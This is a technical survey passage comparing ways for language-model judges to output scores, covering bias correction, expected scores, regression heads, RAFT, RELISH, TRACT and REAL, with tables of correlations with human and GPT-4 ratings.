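If a judge likes certain numbers regardless of the text, it should be possible to measure the preference and subtract it. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five open models for random integers in the range of the scale. Llama and Prometheus favored the highest number, Gemma favored both ends, and Qwen and Mistral often preferred 1. The preferences changed with the range, and they changed again when the scoring instructions came before the request. With $K$ possible scores, the correction adjusts each score's logit:

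$$\tilde{u}_s = u_s + \lambda\left(\log \tfrac{1}{K} - \log p_{\text{random}}(s)\right)$$

The strength $\lambda$ comes from a small set of human-scored examples. With the task instructions included, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of the gain for sentence similarity comes from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while Qwen and Mistral improved by less than 0.01.

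The correction barely improved ratings of helpfulness, where most models gave a 3 to answers that often deserved a 4. The models rarely picked 3 as a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely. How often a model picks a number at random is evidently only a rough guide to its bias toward that number when scoring.

No range is best for every judge. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 on 30 combinations of small judges and datasets, and each scale was best at least once. Expected scores beat most likely scores in most runs. In a further test on 24 combinations, they chose the scoring method on one set of examples and tested it on another. The average rank correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.181 for a fixed 1–10 scale and 0.149 for a fixed 1–5 scale. Choosing with hindsight would have given 0.257, so the choice of scale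 matters, but the best one is hard to identify in advance.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranks the scales differently. Across six benchmarks, judges agreed with people most closely on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale. That study measured absolute agreement, whereas Liu and colleagues measured only the order of the scores. A judge can order texts well on a 10-point scale even if its scores are consistently too high.

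Scoring with letters may avoid the bias toward round numbers. *RubricRefine* (2026) uses a 20-step scale from A to T and takes the expected value over the letters. On M3ToolEval, a test of software agents, this consistently picked better candidates than the ordinary scoring method. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the letters from the effect of the averaging. Models may also be biased toward certain letters.

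### Whether the decimals mean anything

The tie table gives a rough idea of how many decimal places of an expected score are useful. On the 9-point scale, when two expected scores rounded to the same whole number, the answer with the higher expected score was the better one 67% of the time for GPT-4o and 64% for Llama, so the decimals clearly carried information. On the 99-point scale, the same comparison was right only 53% of the time for GPT-4o, which is close to chance, though this figure rests on about 90 pairs. Llama's 61% suggests that its decimals still carried a little more information at that scale. One point on the 99-point scale equals about 0.08 points on the 9-point scale, so for GPT-4o the first decimal of a 9-point expected score is useful and the second probably isn't.

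A half-point difference between two expected scores also may not correspond to half a point on a human rater's scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges' scores with human ratings of student essays. When the human rating rose by one point, the scores of five judges rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average. Some compression is normal when a judge is uncertain, but it makes rounding lose more information, because the scores of two essays that human raters place a full point apart can easily round to the same whole number.

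The decimals in a regression head's scores can be meaningful even if it was trained on whole-number labels. Squared error is lowest when the head predicts the average label, so if 35% of similar texts got a 3 and 65% got a 4, the best prediction is 3.65.

A regression head can learn fractional scores from whole-number labels more accurately if the raters are somewhat inconsistent, provided there are enough similar texts to average out the noise. Suppose a text's true quality is 4.3, and each rater perceives it with a random error and then rounds to the nearest whole number. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 34% of raters give a 5 and 5% give a 3, so the average label is 4.29. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, nearly all raters give a 4 and the average is 4.02, so most of the fraction is lost.

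Scores between whole numbers seem to be hard for judges. In the essay study, one judge, Decider Score, exactly matched only 36% of the human labels that were half-way between two levels, compared with 64% of the other labels. A half-way label can also mean that two raters disagreed, which would make those essays harder for any judge to score.

### Which models return probabilities

Every method above except repeated sampling needs the token probabilities. These are always available for open models, because the developer runs the model. Commercial companies provide less access to them, and their policies change.

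OpenAI's reasoning models mostly don't return token probabilities. Users in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* date the restriction to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. In January 2026, a developer reported in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not if the request also forced the output into a fixed JSON structure. A later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, active until March 2026, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series saying that reasoning models don't support the feature. Developers may therefore have to give up guaranteed formatting to get probabilities, or may not be able to get them at all.

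Gemini 2.5 Flash returns the 20 most probable tokens at each position through Google's Vertex AI, according to *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026). When a score from 1 to 5 is missing from those 20, the paper assigns it a probability of 0.00001. The limit rarely matters on a 5-point scale, but on a 99-point scale it can cut off a substantial share of the distribution. An undated reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* says that Gemini doesn't return probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface.

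These reports don't cover Anthropic's Claude or the newest models from OpenAI and Google. Sending a single test request with the intended settings is the safest way to find out.

*JudgeMoE* gives an idea of what a developer loses without access to the score probabilities. It trains a small network to combine six judges, and Liu and colleagues varied the network's inputs. The average rank correlation with human scores was 0.263 with only the written scores, 0.310 with only expected scores, and 0.367 with both. Adding other summaries of the probabilities, such as their spread, raised it to 0.378.

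### What repeated sampling recovers

Without probabilities, a program can estimate the expected score by averaging repeated samples, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. For the two answers with expected scores of 3.65 and 4.10, the standard deviations are 1.06 and 0.83. The table shows about how often the second answer would get the higher estimate, counting ties as half.

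| Samples per answer | Second answer ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 100 | over 99.9% |

Twenty samples, the number used for G-Eval, are enough for a difference of this size. They help little when a judge puts 99% of its probability on one score, because all 20 will agree 82% of the time. Exact probabilities can still separate two answers scored this way. The service may also restrict sampling. According to a post in the March thread, OpenAI's reasoning models used to have a fixed cutoff that dropped the least likely tokens, roughly the last 2% of the probability. With such a cutoff, rare scores would never appear, however many samples the program took.

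When a judge reasons before scoring, each sample includes a new rationale, so averaging the scores accounts for disagreement between rationales, which token probabilities from a single run don't capture. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and it requires generating a full rationale for each sample. Some developers instead ask the model to state its confidence. *MADRAG* (2026), an essay-scoring system, does this with GPT-5. This takes only one run, but the stated confidence is also generated text and may be as coarse as the score.

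## Controlled experiments that change only the output

A developer can try expected scores on an existing judge, but has to train a regression head before testing it. A fair comparison therefore requires training several versions of one model that differ only in their output. Few studies fully isolate the output, because the loss or the amount of tuning usually changes with it.

### PHUDGE

Deshwal and Chawla made an early comparison of this kind in 2024. They trained Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on the Feedback Collection, a set of about 100,000 examples written by GPT-4. Each example contains a question, an answer, a rubric, a reference answer, and GPT-4's feedback and score from 1 to 5. The generative version learned to write the feedback and the score, while the versions with heads output only the score.

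The generative version's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with GPT-4's scores on test data from the same collection. The regression version reached 0.93 on familiar rubrics and 0.95 on new ones. A classification head trained with cross-entropy also did well, but it began to overfit about halfway through training and its squared error was disappointing. Training it with the squared earth mover's distance mostly eliminated the overfitting.

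The regression and generative models also differed in how they were trained. Deshwal and Chawla updated all the weights of the generative model that scored 0.91, but they trained the regression model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. To make the regression model more versatile, they also removed the rubric or the reference answer at random from its training examples, but not from the generative model's. These removals probably don't explain the result on familiar rubrics, where a regression model trained on unaltered examples did about 1% better still.

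A bigger problem is that the generative version also had to write feedback. Judging by the length limits for the two kinds of model (1,656 and 1,488 tokens), the feedback took up very roughly 170 tokens. Cross-entropy gives each feedback token the same weight as the score, so most of the generative model's training went into the wording of the feedback. A version that wrote only the digit would have been a better control, but the experiment didn't include one.

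The regression model did much worse on other data. The table compares it with the Prometheus models, open judges that write feedback before giving a score. Vicuna and FLASK are sets of questions. GPT-4 scored the answers to both sets, and people also scored the answers to FLASK.

| Correlation | New rubrics, Feedback Collection | Vicuna | FLASK, GPT-4 | FLASK, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 with regression head | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
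| Prometheus 7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The difference in performance on unfamiliar data seems more likely to come from the training data than from the head. The first Prometheus models also wrote feedback, but the 7B version did about as badly on FLASK as Phi-3. They had trained on the Feedback Collection too, whereas Prometheus 2 had additional training data with pairs of answers. Deshwal and Chawla don't report how their own generative version did on Vicuna or FLASK, which would have helped to settle this.

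### RAFT on review ratings

Lukasik and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in the RAFT paper. They fine-tuned all the weights of Google's Gemma-2 models on 10,000 Amazon reviews per product category to predict the reviewer's star rating. None of the models wrote a rationale. The table shows the typical error in stars. Models in the "expected" column had the same cross-entropy training as those in the column before it, but their prediction is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

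| Category and model size | Untrained, written | Cross-entropy, written | Cross-entropy, expected | Regression head | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless, 2B | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Wireless, 9B | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Personal care, 2B | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Personal care, 9B | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Music, 2B | 1.30 | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
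| Music, 9B | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

These columns separate the effect of the readout from that of the loss. After cross-entropy training, switching from the written rating to the expected rating lowers the average error over the six rows from 0.83 to 0.73. Keeping the expected rating but training with squared error, as RAFT does, lowers it further to 0.48. A regression head trained with squared error averages 0.50. So the loss matters much more here than whether the score comes from a new head or the ordinary output layer.

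For a judge, the remaining difference between the head and RAFT is small. If two reviews are one star apart and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a judge with a typical error of 0.46 orders them correctly 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% for an error of 0.45 and 80% for an error of 0.83.

RAFT didn't always have the lower error either. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, its error on wireless products was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the head, but on music its error was 0.49, compared with 0.47 for the head. On sentence similarity, PaLM-2 with 1 billion parameters did about equally well with both.

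### Whether cross-entropy had a fair chance

The cross-entropy results are suspiciously poor. With the 27B model, training lowered the error of the written ratings only from 0.87 to 0.83 on wireless products and from 1.26 to 1.23 on music. Smaller models trained on the same reviews did better. The paper also gives two figures for the 2B model on wireless products, 0.70 in the main results and 0.83 in a later comparison.

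Rounding to whole numbers explains only part of the error. If the 27B RAFT model rounded its ratings for wireless products, the typical rounding error of 0.29 would raise its error from 0.44 to about

$$\sqrt{0.44^2 + 0.29^2} \approx 0.53$$

The most likely rating isn't always the one nearest the mean, so the increase in error could be larger. But if the most likely rating has a probability of at least one half, reporting it instead of the mean can at most double the expected squared error. That limits the error to $0.44\sqrt{2}$, or 0.62. The measured 0.83 is well above this, so the model trained with cross-entropy had probably not learned the right probabilities.

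The results were different on a much larger dataset of about 800,000 movie ratings. The 2B model had an error of 0.95 with cross-entropy and written ratings, 0.91 with a regression head and 0.89 with RAFT. Rounding RAFT's predictions would raise their error to about 0.94, nearly the same as that of the written ratings. With this much data, the model trained with cross-entropy may have learned the probabilities quite well, and using its expected rating might have removed most of the difference from RAFT. Lukasik and colleagues don't report the error of expected ratings for this dataset.

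They also tested the loss from Lemma 4, which favors certainty about a single whole number. On sentence similarity, the 9B model had an error of 0.98 with this loss and 0.40 with RAFT. Rounding alone would only raise 0.40 to about 0.49, so this loss must also have made training harder.

### Starting from random weights

Lukasik and colleagues attribute RAFT's lead over regression heads to the better starting point it gets from pretraining. To test this, they repeated the experiment on wireless products using a backbone with random weights instead of pretrained ones.

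| Error, 2B model | Cross-entropy | Regression head | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, pretrained | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Reviews, random weights | training failed | 0.94 | 1.85 |
| Artificial data, pretrained | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Artificial data, random weights | 2.536 | 0.327 | 1.704 |

With random weights, the regression head did far better than RAFT, both on the reviews and on an artificial task of predicting one number from another. All the methods did much worse than they did with a pretrained backbone. RAFT evidently depends more on pretraining than the head does.

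It is less clear what RAFT gets from pretraining. Lukasik and colleagues reversed the digits in pretrained models, so that the token "1" counted as five stars and "5" as one star. This should hurt RAFT if it relies on the meaning of the digits. Its ratings did start upside down, but after training its error on wireless products was 0.48 for the 2B model and 0.46 for the 9B model, almost the same as with the normal order and no worse than the regression head's. When the names of the months from January to May replaced the digits, the 2B model did badly on two of the three categories, with errors of 0.83 and 0.85, but about as well as with digits on the third.

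The failure with random weights may simply come from RAFT's starting point. Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and a random model gives each of them roughly the same probability. RAFT's formula doesn't divide by the total probability of the score tokens, so its first prediction is about 15/256,000, or almost zero stars. Training must first move nearly all the probability to the five score tokens, whereas a regression head can get close to the average rating just by adjusting its constant. Dividing by the total would let RAFT start from about 3 stars instead of 0, and a test with that change would show how much of the failure comes from the starting point.

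Lukasik and colleagues also compared designs of the regression head. With the 9B model, the error was 0.46 when the head used the logit of one designated token and 0.47 when it used the average of all the tokens' states. Replacing the average with the maximum or minimum of each number across the tokens raised the error to 1.13 and 1.18, respectively. Letting training adjust RAFT's fixed weights of 1 to 5 brought no improvement.

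### RELISH

In *RELISH*, Su and Lease instead consider the case where the developer freezes the backbone and trains only the head. This takes little compute, and several heads can share one backbone. However, a frozen model's internal states are suited to predicting the next token, and the information needed for a score may be scattered over many of them.

The usual remedy is to average the states of all tokens, but this can drown out local details. Suppose a translation has 30 tokens and one of them is a serious mistake. In a plain average, the state at that token has a weight of 1/30. The RELISH head learns which tokens to emphasize, in these steps:

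1. It shrinks each token's state to 256 numbers.
2. It starts with a summary vector, also of 256 numbers, which is the same for every text and which training has adjusted.
3. It computes how well the summary vector matches each token, and a softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one.
4. It adds the weighted average of the tokens' vectors to the summary vector and passes the result through a small network.
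5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 twice more with the updated summary.
6. A linear layer turns the final summary into a score.

If the mistaken token has a match of 5 and the other 29 have a match of 0, its weight is $e^5/(e^5+29)$, or about 0.84. The head does this with eight sets of weights at once, so it can emphasize different tokens for different reasons. The summary changes after each round, so the result of one round can affect which tokens the head emphasizes in the next.

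Su and Lease tested the head on six datasets: two on sentence similarity, three on translation quality and one on the quality of statistical programs written by AI. The backbones were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and 32B, and Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the average correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100. The last column excludes the dataset of statistical programs.

| Method | Backbone | Six datasets | Five datasets |
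|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, untrained | frozen | 55.0 | 61.0 |
| Linear head on averaged states | frozen | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| Small network on averaged states | frozen | 56.3 | 64.7 |
| Written score after cross-entropy | LoRA | 57.2 | 61.7 |
| Expected score after cross-entropy | LoRA | 61.8 | 66.8 |
| RAFT | LoRA | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| RELISH | frozen | 72.9 | 76.3 |

RELISH had the highest average, although it trains only about 3.5 million weights and RAFT trains 21 to 134 million. The small network trains about as many weights as RELISH, so the difference between their averages comes from how they combine the tokens rather than from size.

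The linear head did worse than asking the untrained model to write a score. An error in the experiment may explain part of this gap. On the programs, the linear head had a correlation of 0.022 with all four backbones, and the small network had 0.158 with three of them. Four different models would be very unlikely to give identical results if the heads were detecting anything about the quality of the code. Without this dataset, the small network's lead over the untrained model's written score grows from 1.3 to 3.7 points, but the linear head still comes last.

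Correlation also doesn't show one benefit of training a head, because it doesn't measure whether scores are systematically too high or too low. The typical error was 25.1% of the scale for the untrained written score, 23.1% for the linear head, 17.8% for the small network and 12.6% for RELISH.

RELISH's lead over RAFT depends partly on its loss. Su and Lease trained it with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few badly wrong predictions have less influence. When they switched to squared error, the loss that RAFT uses, RELISH's average on the five datasets fell from 76.3 to 74.2, and its lead over RAFT, which averages 71.5, shrank from 4.8 points to 2.7. Su and Lease call this effect modest, though it accounts for almost half of the lead. Nobody has tried RAFT with the Huber loss in this setup.

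The number of rounds mattered less than the learned weights. One round worked well, and a second improved results for most backbones. Qwen3 8B, the exception, did best with one round.

### Small training sets

The ranking of RAFT and RELISH reverses when there are few training examples. Su and Lease trained both on 64 to 2,048 examples of sentence similarity and of English-to-Chinese translation. RAFT had the higher correlation on both tasks with 64 to 256 examples. RELISH overtook it by 512 examples on sentence similarity and by 1,024 on translation.

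This fits their different starting points, since RELISH has to learn millions of weights from scratch. But the advantage applies mainly to ranking. On translation, RELISH had the lower error even with 64 examples. It predicts how far a score lies from the average of the training scores, so even a poorly trained head gives scores in the right range.

In the RAFT paper's experiments, where training updates the whole backbone, the methods differed very little when the dataset was small. With 1,000 examples of sentence similarity, the 9B model had an error of 0.57 when trained with cross-entropy to write scores as text, 0.57 with a regression head and 0.56 with RAFT. A developer with a thousand labeled answers may therefore gain more by labeling another thousand than by choosing a different output.

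### Written numbers that match heads

The comparisons so far favor squared error over cross-entropy, but some researchers have obtained good results by training a model to write numbers digit by digit. Song and Bahri compared a decoder that does this with ordinary regression heads on tables of data, such as measurements of houses with their prices. They used the same type of network to process the inputs for every method, and they tuned each method's settings. The decoder had one layer and less than 10% of all the weights.

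The decoder ranked the test examples better than a regression head in most cases on a collection of real datasets with up to 10,000 training examples each. The two were nearly tied on artificial functions with about 100,000 examples. The rank correlation (times 100) was 89.6 for the decoder and 89.1 for the regression head with five input variables, and 86.1 and 86.8 with twenty.

The decoder was trained only with cross-entropy and had no pretraining, so it had to learn from the examples that 3 is closer to 4 than to 9. The decoder is therefore a counterexample to the idea that cross-entropy is unsuitable for numbers. Song and Bahri also found that a histogram head, a classification head with many classes, did worse than the decoder on most of the real datasets. The histogram head needs separate weights for every class, which is much less of a handicap with five scores than with a thousand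 bins.

A single wrong token can ruin a number written digit by digit. If a model averages several sampled numbers and one of them has the wrong exponent, the average may be useless. Song and Bahri reduced this problem by training the decoder to write the same number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit. This lowered the error substantially, although too many repetitions made the task harder to learn. A judge restricted to whole scores from 1 to 5 can't make such extreme errors.

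Chen and colleagues (December 2025) used reinforcement learning to further train decoders already trained with cross-entropy. Their method rewards the decoder when the complete number it generates has a small squared error. They report that this consistently beat both regression heads and histogram heads in tests that included more than 100 tabular datasets and tasks where the model predicts measurements of computer code.

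The code predictions build on the work of Akhauri and colleagues. A program's memory use can range from a few bytes to billions, which is awkward for a head, whereas a model that writes an exponent can cover that range without rescaling. Su and Lease accept that written numbers can match or beat heads after very large-scale training, but they object that such work relies on huge proprietary datasets, such as logs from a company's own computers, which most developers don't have. This objection applies less to Song and Bahri's experiments with tables, where 10,000 examples were enough.

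### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest disagreement concerns plain regression heads, which do almost as well as RAFT in the RAFT paper and worse than an untrained model in *RELISH*. Both papers include the same benchmark of sentence similarity, with somewhat different splits, so a rough comparison is possible:

| Model | Backbone | Error on the 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, regression head | fully tuned | 0.54 |
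| Gemma-2 9B, regression head | fully tuned | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, linear head | frozen | 1.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B, linear head | frozen | 1.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B, RELISH | frozen | 0.59 |

A fully tuned model with 2 billion parameters and a simple head did better than a frozen model more than ten times as large, even when the frozen model had the RELISH head. Lukasik and colleagues found the same effect in RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. With averaged states, RoBERTa's error was 1.08 with a frozen backbone and 0.63 with a tuned one. Deshwal and Chawla got their worst results when they trained only the regression head of Phi-3, and better ones as they let LoRA change more of the model.

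Tuning the backbone helps a head only if the backbone is trained for that head. Su and Lease tested heads on backbones tuned with LoRA, but that tuning used cross-entropy to teach the backbones to write scores as text. The linear head's average correlation barely changed, from 44.4 to 44.9. The RAFT paper instead tunes the backbone on the head's squared error. *RELISH* doesn't include a head trained this way in its main comparison, so it doesn't show that a plain head is a poor choice for a developer who can tune the whole model.

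This also explains why pooling, the method of combining the tokens' states, seems vital in one paper and unimportant in the other. A tuned backbone can learn to put the relevant information where the head reads it, so using the last token's state works about as well as averaging them all. With a frozen backbone, the head has to extract the information from the states as they are.

The results for cross-entropy are harder to reconcile. It did badly on the product reviews, fairly well on the 800,000 movie ratings and very well in Song and Bahri's experiments. The amount of data can't fully explain this, since Song and Bahri needed no more examples than there were reviews. But they tuned the decoder's settings extensively, including how it turns its probabilities into a single prediction. They also mostly measured how well it ranked examples, whereas the review experiments measured the error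 in stars. This difference in metrics may explain part of the disagreement.

### From star ratings to judging

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that are easier than judging. A product reviewer has usually said whether the product is good, and the model only has to convert that opinion into a star rating. In sentence similarity tasks, the model compares two short texts that are both in the prompt. A judge may have to notice that a fluent, confident answer is wrong, which requires knowledge that neither the question nor the answer provides. It may also have to apply a rubric it wasn't trained on.

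Translation quality is closer to judging, because one mistranslated word can spoil a sentence that otherwise reads well. The statistical programs are closer still, since experts rated whether the code was correct, would run and was easy to read. The choice of output made more difference on these tasks in Su and Lease's results. RELISH's correlation, averaged over the four backbones, was 0.03 higher than RAFT's on the best-known similarity benchmark and 0.05 to 0.08 higher on the three translation datasets. Its lead on the programs averaged about 0.13 for the three smaller backbones. The last figure is uncertain because only 321 programs were used for training and 200 for testing, but it suggests that experiments with reviews and sentence similarity could underestimate how much the choice of output matters for a judge.

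The experiments also differ in their labels. Star ratings come from the reviewers themselves, so each review has a definite right answer. PHUDGE is the only one of these experiments that trained a judge of chatbot answers, and its labels came from GPT-4. A high correlation with those labels means that Phi-3 learned to imitate GPT-4, including any mistakes and biases. On FLASK answers scored by people, the correlation was only 0.37.

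Apart from PHUDGE's generative version, none of these models wrote any reasoning before its score. The lack of reasoning probably matters little for recognizing an unhappy customer, but it could matter much more for checking a long calculation, which a judge might need to work through step by step.

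## Experiments in which the judge reasons before scoring

The main argument for letting a judge generate text is that one forward pass does a fixed amount of work. A 32-layer model processes the last token through the same 32 layers whether the answer it is judging is a greeting or a two-page proof. If the judge writes a rationale first, each new token adds another pass through all the layers, and the judge can build on intermediate results it has already written, such as the corrected value of a sum. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument against ordinary scalar reward models, which have to do all their reasoning implicitly in a single pass.

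The argument that judges score better when they reason first supports generating a rationale, but not writing the score as text, since a program can also apply a regression head or compute an expected score after the reasoning. To test whether the rationale helps, researchers have to vary it while keeping the loss and the method of reading out the score the same, and only some of the experiments do this.

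### Reasoning switched on and off

Some models can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights, so the two modes are simple to compare. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. In the last column, the judge didn't reason, but its prompt included a rubric for the type of question.

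| Category | No reasoning | Reasoning | Rubric, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Math and code | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.82 times as much arithmetic, though the waiting time grows much more. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and took about eight times as much arithmetic. Safety is the exception, because a good answer there follows a policy, and a judge with that policy in its prompt doesn't need to work out what makes an answer good.

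Reasoning before scoring raised the accuracy of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 52% to 70% on math and code. It didn't make up for the model's lack of ability on hard chat and safety, where accuracy with or without reasoning stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran similar tests with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in math and coding, and helped little or did harm in safety and knowledge. In the cases they examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. As the models grew, judgments with and without reasoning disagreed on fewer pairs. *Multi-Crit* (2025) reports similar results for judges that evaluate answers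 about images, finding that smaller models gain more from reasoning than larger ones and that gains are bigger for verifiable reasoning than for open-ended tasks.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router, a small model that decides for each pair whether the judge should reason, within a compute budget. Because the mix of questions may change after deployment, training gives extra weight to the examples the router handles worst and those that use the most compute. They report that the router balances accuracy and compute better than other routers on unfamiliar data.

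All these comparisons are limited because the models had learned to reason during their original training but had not been trained to judge, either with or without reasoning first. A model trained to give good scores immediately might close part of the gap.

### TRACT

Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, tested this by combining rationales with the RAFT loss, the squared error of the expected score. Their judge writes a rationale $s$ that always ends with the same phrase, so the program knows where to read the probabilities of the scores 1 to 5. The loss for one training example is

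$$\ell = \lambda\Big(y^* - \sum_{y=1}^{5} y\,p(y \mid x, s)\Big)^2 - \log p(s, y^* \mid x)$$

The first term is the RAFT loss, computed after the rationale. The second is ordinary cross-entropy on the rationale and the correct score, which keeps the judge able to write. Training has two stages:

1. The base model trains on the Feedback Collection, with GPT-4's rationales and scores.
2. The resulting judge writes its own rationale for every training example. A program discards the judge's scores and attaches the original correct ones. The base model then trains on these new examples from the beginning, with the same loss.

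The table shows the average correlation with the reference scores on four test sets for Mistral-7B. The first column gives the source of the rationales used in training. At test time, every judge that uses rationales writes its own.

| Rationales | Loss | Readout | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | cross-entropy | written score | 0.488 |
| none | RAFT | expected score | 0.623 |
| GPT-4 | cross-entropy | written score | 0.557 |
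| GPT-4 | combined | expected score | 0.556 |
| self-written | cross-entropy | written score | 0.521 |
| self-written | cross-entropy | expected score | 0.617 |
| self-written (TRACT) | combined | expected score | 0.650 |

The correlation rises by 0.162 from the first row to the last. Switching to RAFT without rationales adds 0.135, and including rationales as well adds another 0.027. If rationales are added first, they contribute 0.069 and the remaining changes contribute 0.093. Reasoning therefore accounts for between a sixth and about two-fifths of the improvement, depending on the order. The RAFT judge without rationales also achieves a higher correlation than the usual design, a judge trained with cross-entropy to write a rationale and a score, and it needs only one forward pass.

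The small gain from reasoning also varies by test set. RAFT and TRACT have nearly the same correlation on the test set that resembles the training data (0.932 and 0.931) and similar correlations on FLASK (0.509 and 0.518). Most of the difference comes from MT-Bench, which contains longer conversations. The correlation there rises from 0.483 with RAFT to 0.555 with TRACT, but MT-Bench has only 320 responses, so a correlation of about 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.04.

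The readout seems to matter more here than the loss. With self-written rationales, switching from the written to the expected score raises the correlation by 0.096, and switching from cross-entropy to the combined loss raises it by another 0.033. For star ratings, Lukasik and colleagues found that the loss made the bigger difference. The choice of measure may explain the discrepancy, since squared-error training is good at removing systematic errors, which don't affect a correlation.

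### Why the judge should train on its own rationales

The judge trained on GPT-4's rationales with the combined loss has the most surprising result in the table. It scores 0.556, worse than the RAFT judge that doesn't reason at all. Chiang and colleagues explain this with a further test on the training examples. The first-stage judge's scores had a typical error of 0.12 points when they gave it GPT-4's rationale, but 0.63 when it wrote its own rationale for the same example.

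GPT-4 produced both the rationales and the scores, so a score of 4 is easy to predict from a rationale that praises an answer and notes one small flaw. The judge can learn to predict the score from the rationale without learning much about the answer. At test time it has to use its own weaker rationales instead of GPT-4's, and it relies on them just as much.

Training on self-written rationales removes the mismatch. Some of these rationales are wrong but are still paired with the correct score, so the judge learns how much to rely on what it has written. Its error on the training examples was 0.45 with both the rationales it trained on and new ones. The rationales' limited reliability would also explain why they do badly with written scores (0.521). A partly reliable rationale should leave the judge with several plausible scores, and reporting only one discards that uncertainty.

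The second stage has to start from the base model. When Chiang and colleagues continued from the first-stage judge instead, the correlation fell to 0.515, perhaps because that judge had already learned to rely too much on its rationales. The two parts of the loss, cross-entropy and squared error, also have to be used at the same time. When they trained with cross-entropy first and then with squared error alone, the judge wrote incoherent and sometimes very long rationales, and often omitted the phrase that marks the place for the score.

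Averaging over several rationales hardly changed TRACT's results. It improved the judge trained with cross-entropy, but that judge still performed worse than TRACT with a single rationale.

### REAL

In its second stage, TRACT trains the judge to imitate all its earlier rationales, good or bad. *REAL* instead uses reinforcement learning to make the useful ones more likely. The judge writes several rationales $c$ for the same text, and each gets the reward

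$$r(c) = -\big(\hat{y}(x,c) - y^*\big)^2 + \lambda \log p(y^* \mid x, c)$$

where $\hat{y}(x,c)$ is the expected score after that rationale. Usually in reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the model. Here it depends on the judge's own probabilities, so its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla E[r] = E\big[\,r(c)\,\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla r(c)\,\big]$$

The first part raises the probability of rationales with high rewards. The second improves the score probabilities that follow a given rationale, as in ordinary training. TRACT has only the second kind of update for its scores.

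Suppose the correct score is 5. After one rationale the judge assigns probability 0.9 to "5" and 0.1 to "4", and after another it assigns 0.6 to "5" and 0.4 to "4". A reward for the correct written score treats the two rationales as equally good. The expected scores are 4.9 and 4.6, with squared errors of 0.01 and 0.16, so REAL favors the first. This matters because the judge already gets many scores right when training starts, and a reward that can't distinguish between correct scores provides little further training signal.

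The average correlations on the same four test sets support this:

| Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TRACT | 0.632 | 0.631 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for exact matches | 0.641 | 0.632 |
| Reinforcement learning, squared error of the most likely score | 0.634 | not given |
| REAL | 0.679 | 0.670 |

Using squared error as the reward does not help if the program first reduces the distribution to its most likely score. REAL's gains come from the three test sets that differ from the training data. With Mistral, the correlation fell from 0.939 to 0.932 on the test set similar to the training data but rose from 0.521 to 0.593 on MT-Bench. With Qwen3-32B, the average correlation was 0.710, up from 0.626 after supervised training.

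Unlike most of TRACT's improvement, this one seems to come from better reasoning. Mistral still reached a correlation of 0.673 when the researchers removed the second part of the gradient, so that training only selected among rationales. This selection requires a lot of generated text during training. The main results use 16 rationales per example, and with four the correlation was only 0.637, barely above the starting point. After training, one rationale is enough, since averaging over ten raised the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681.

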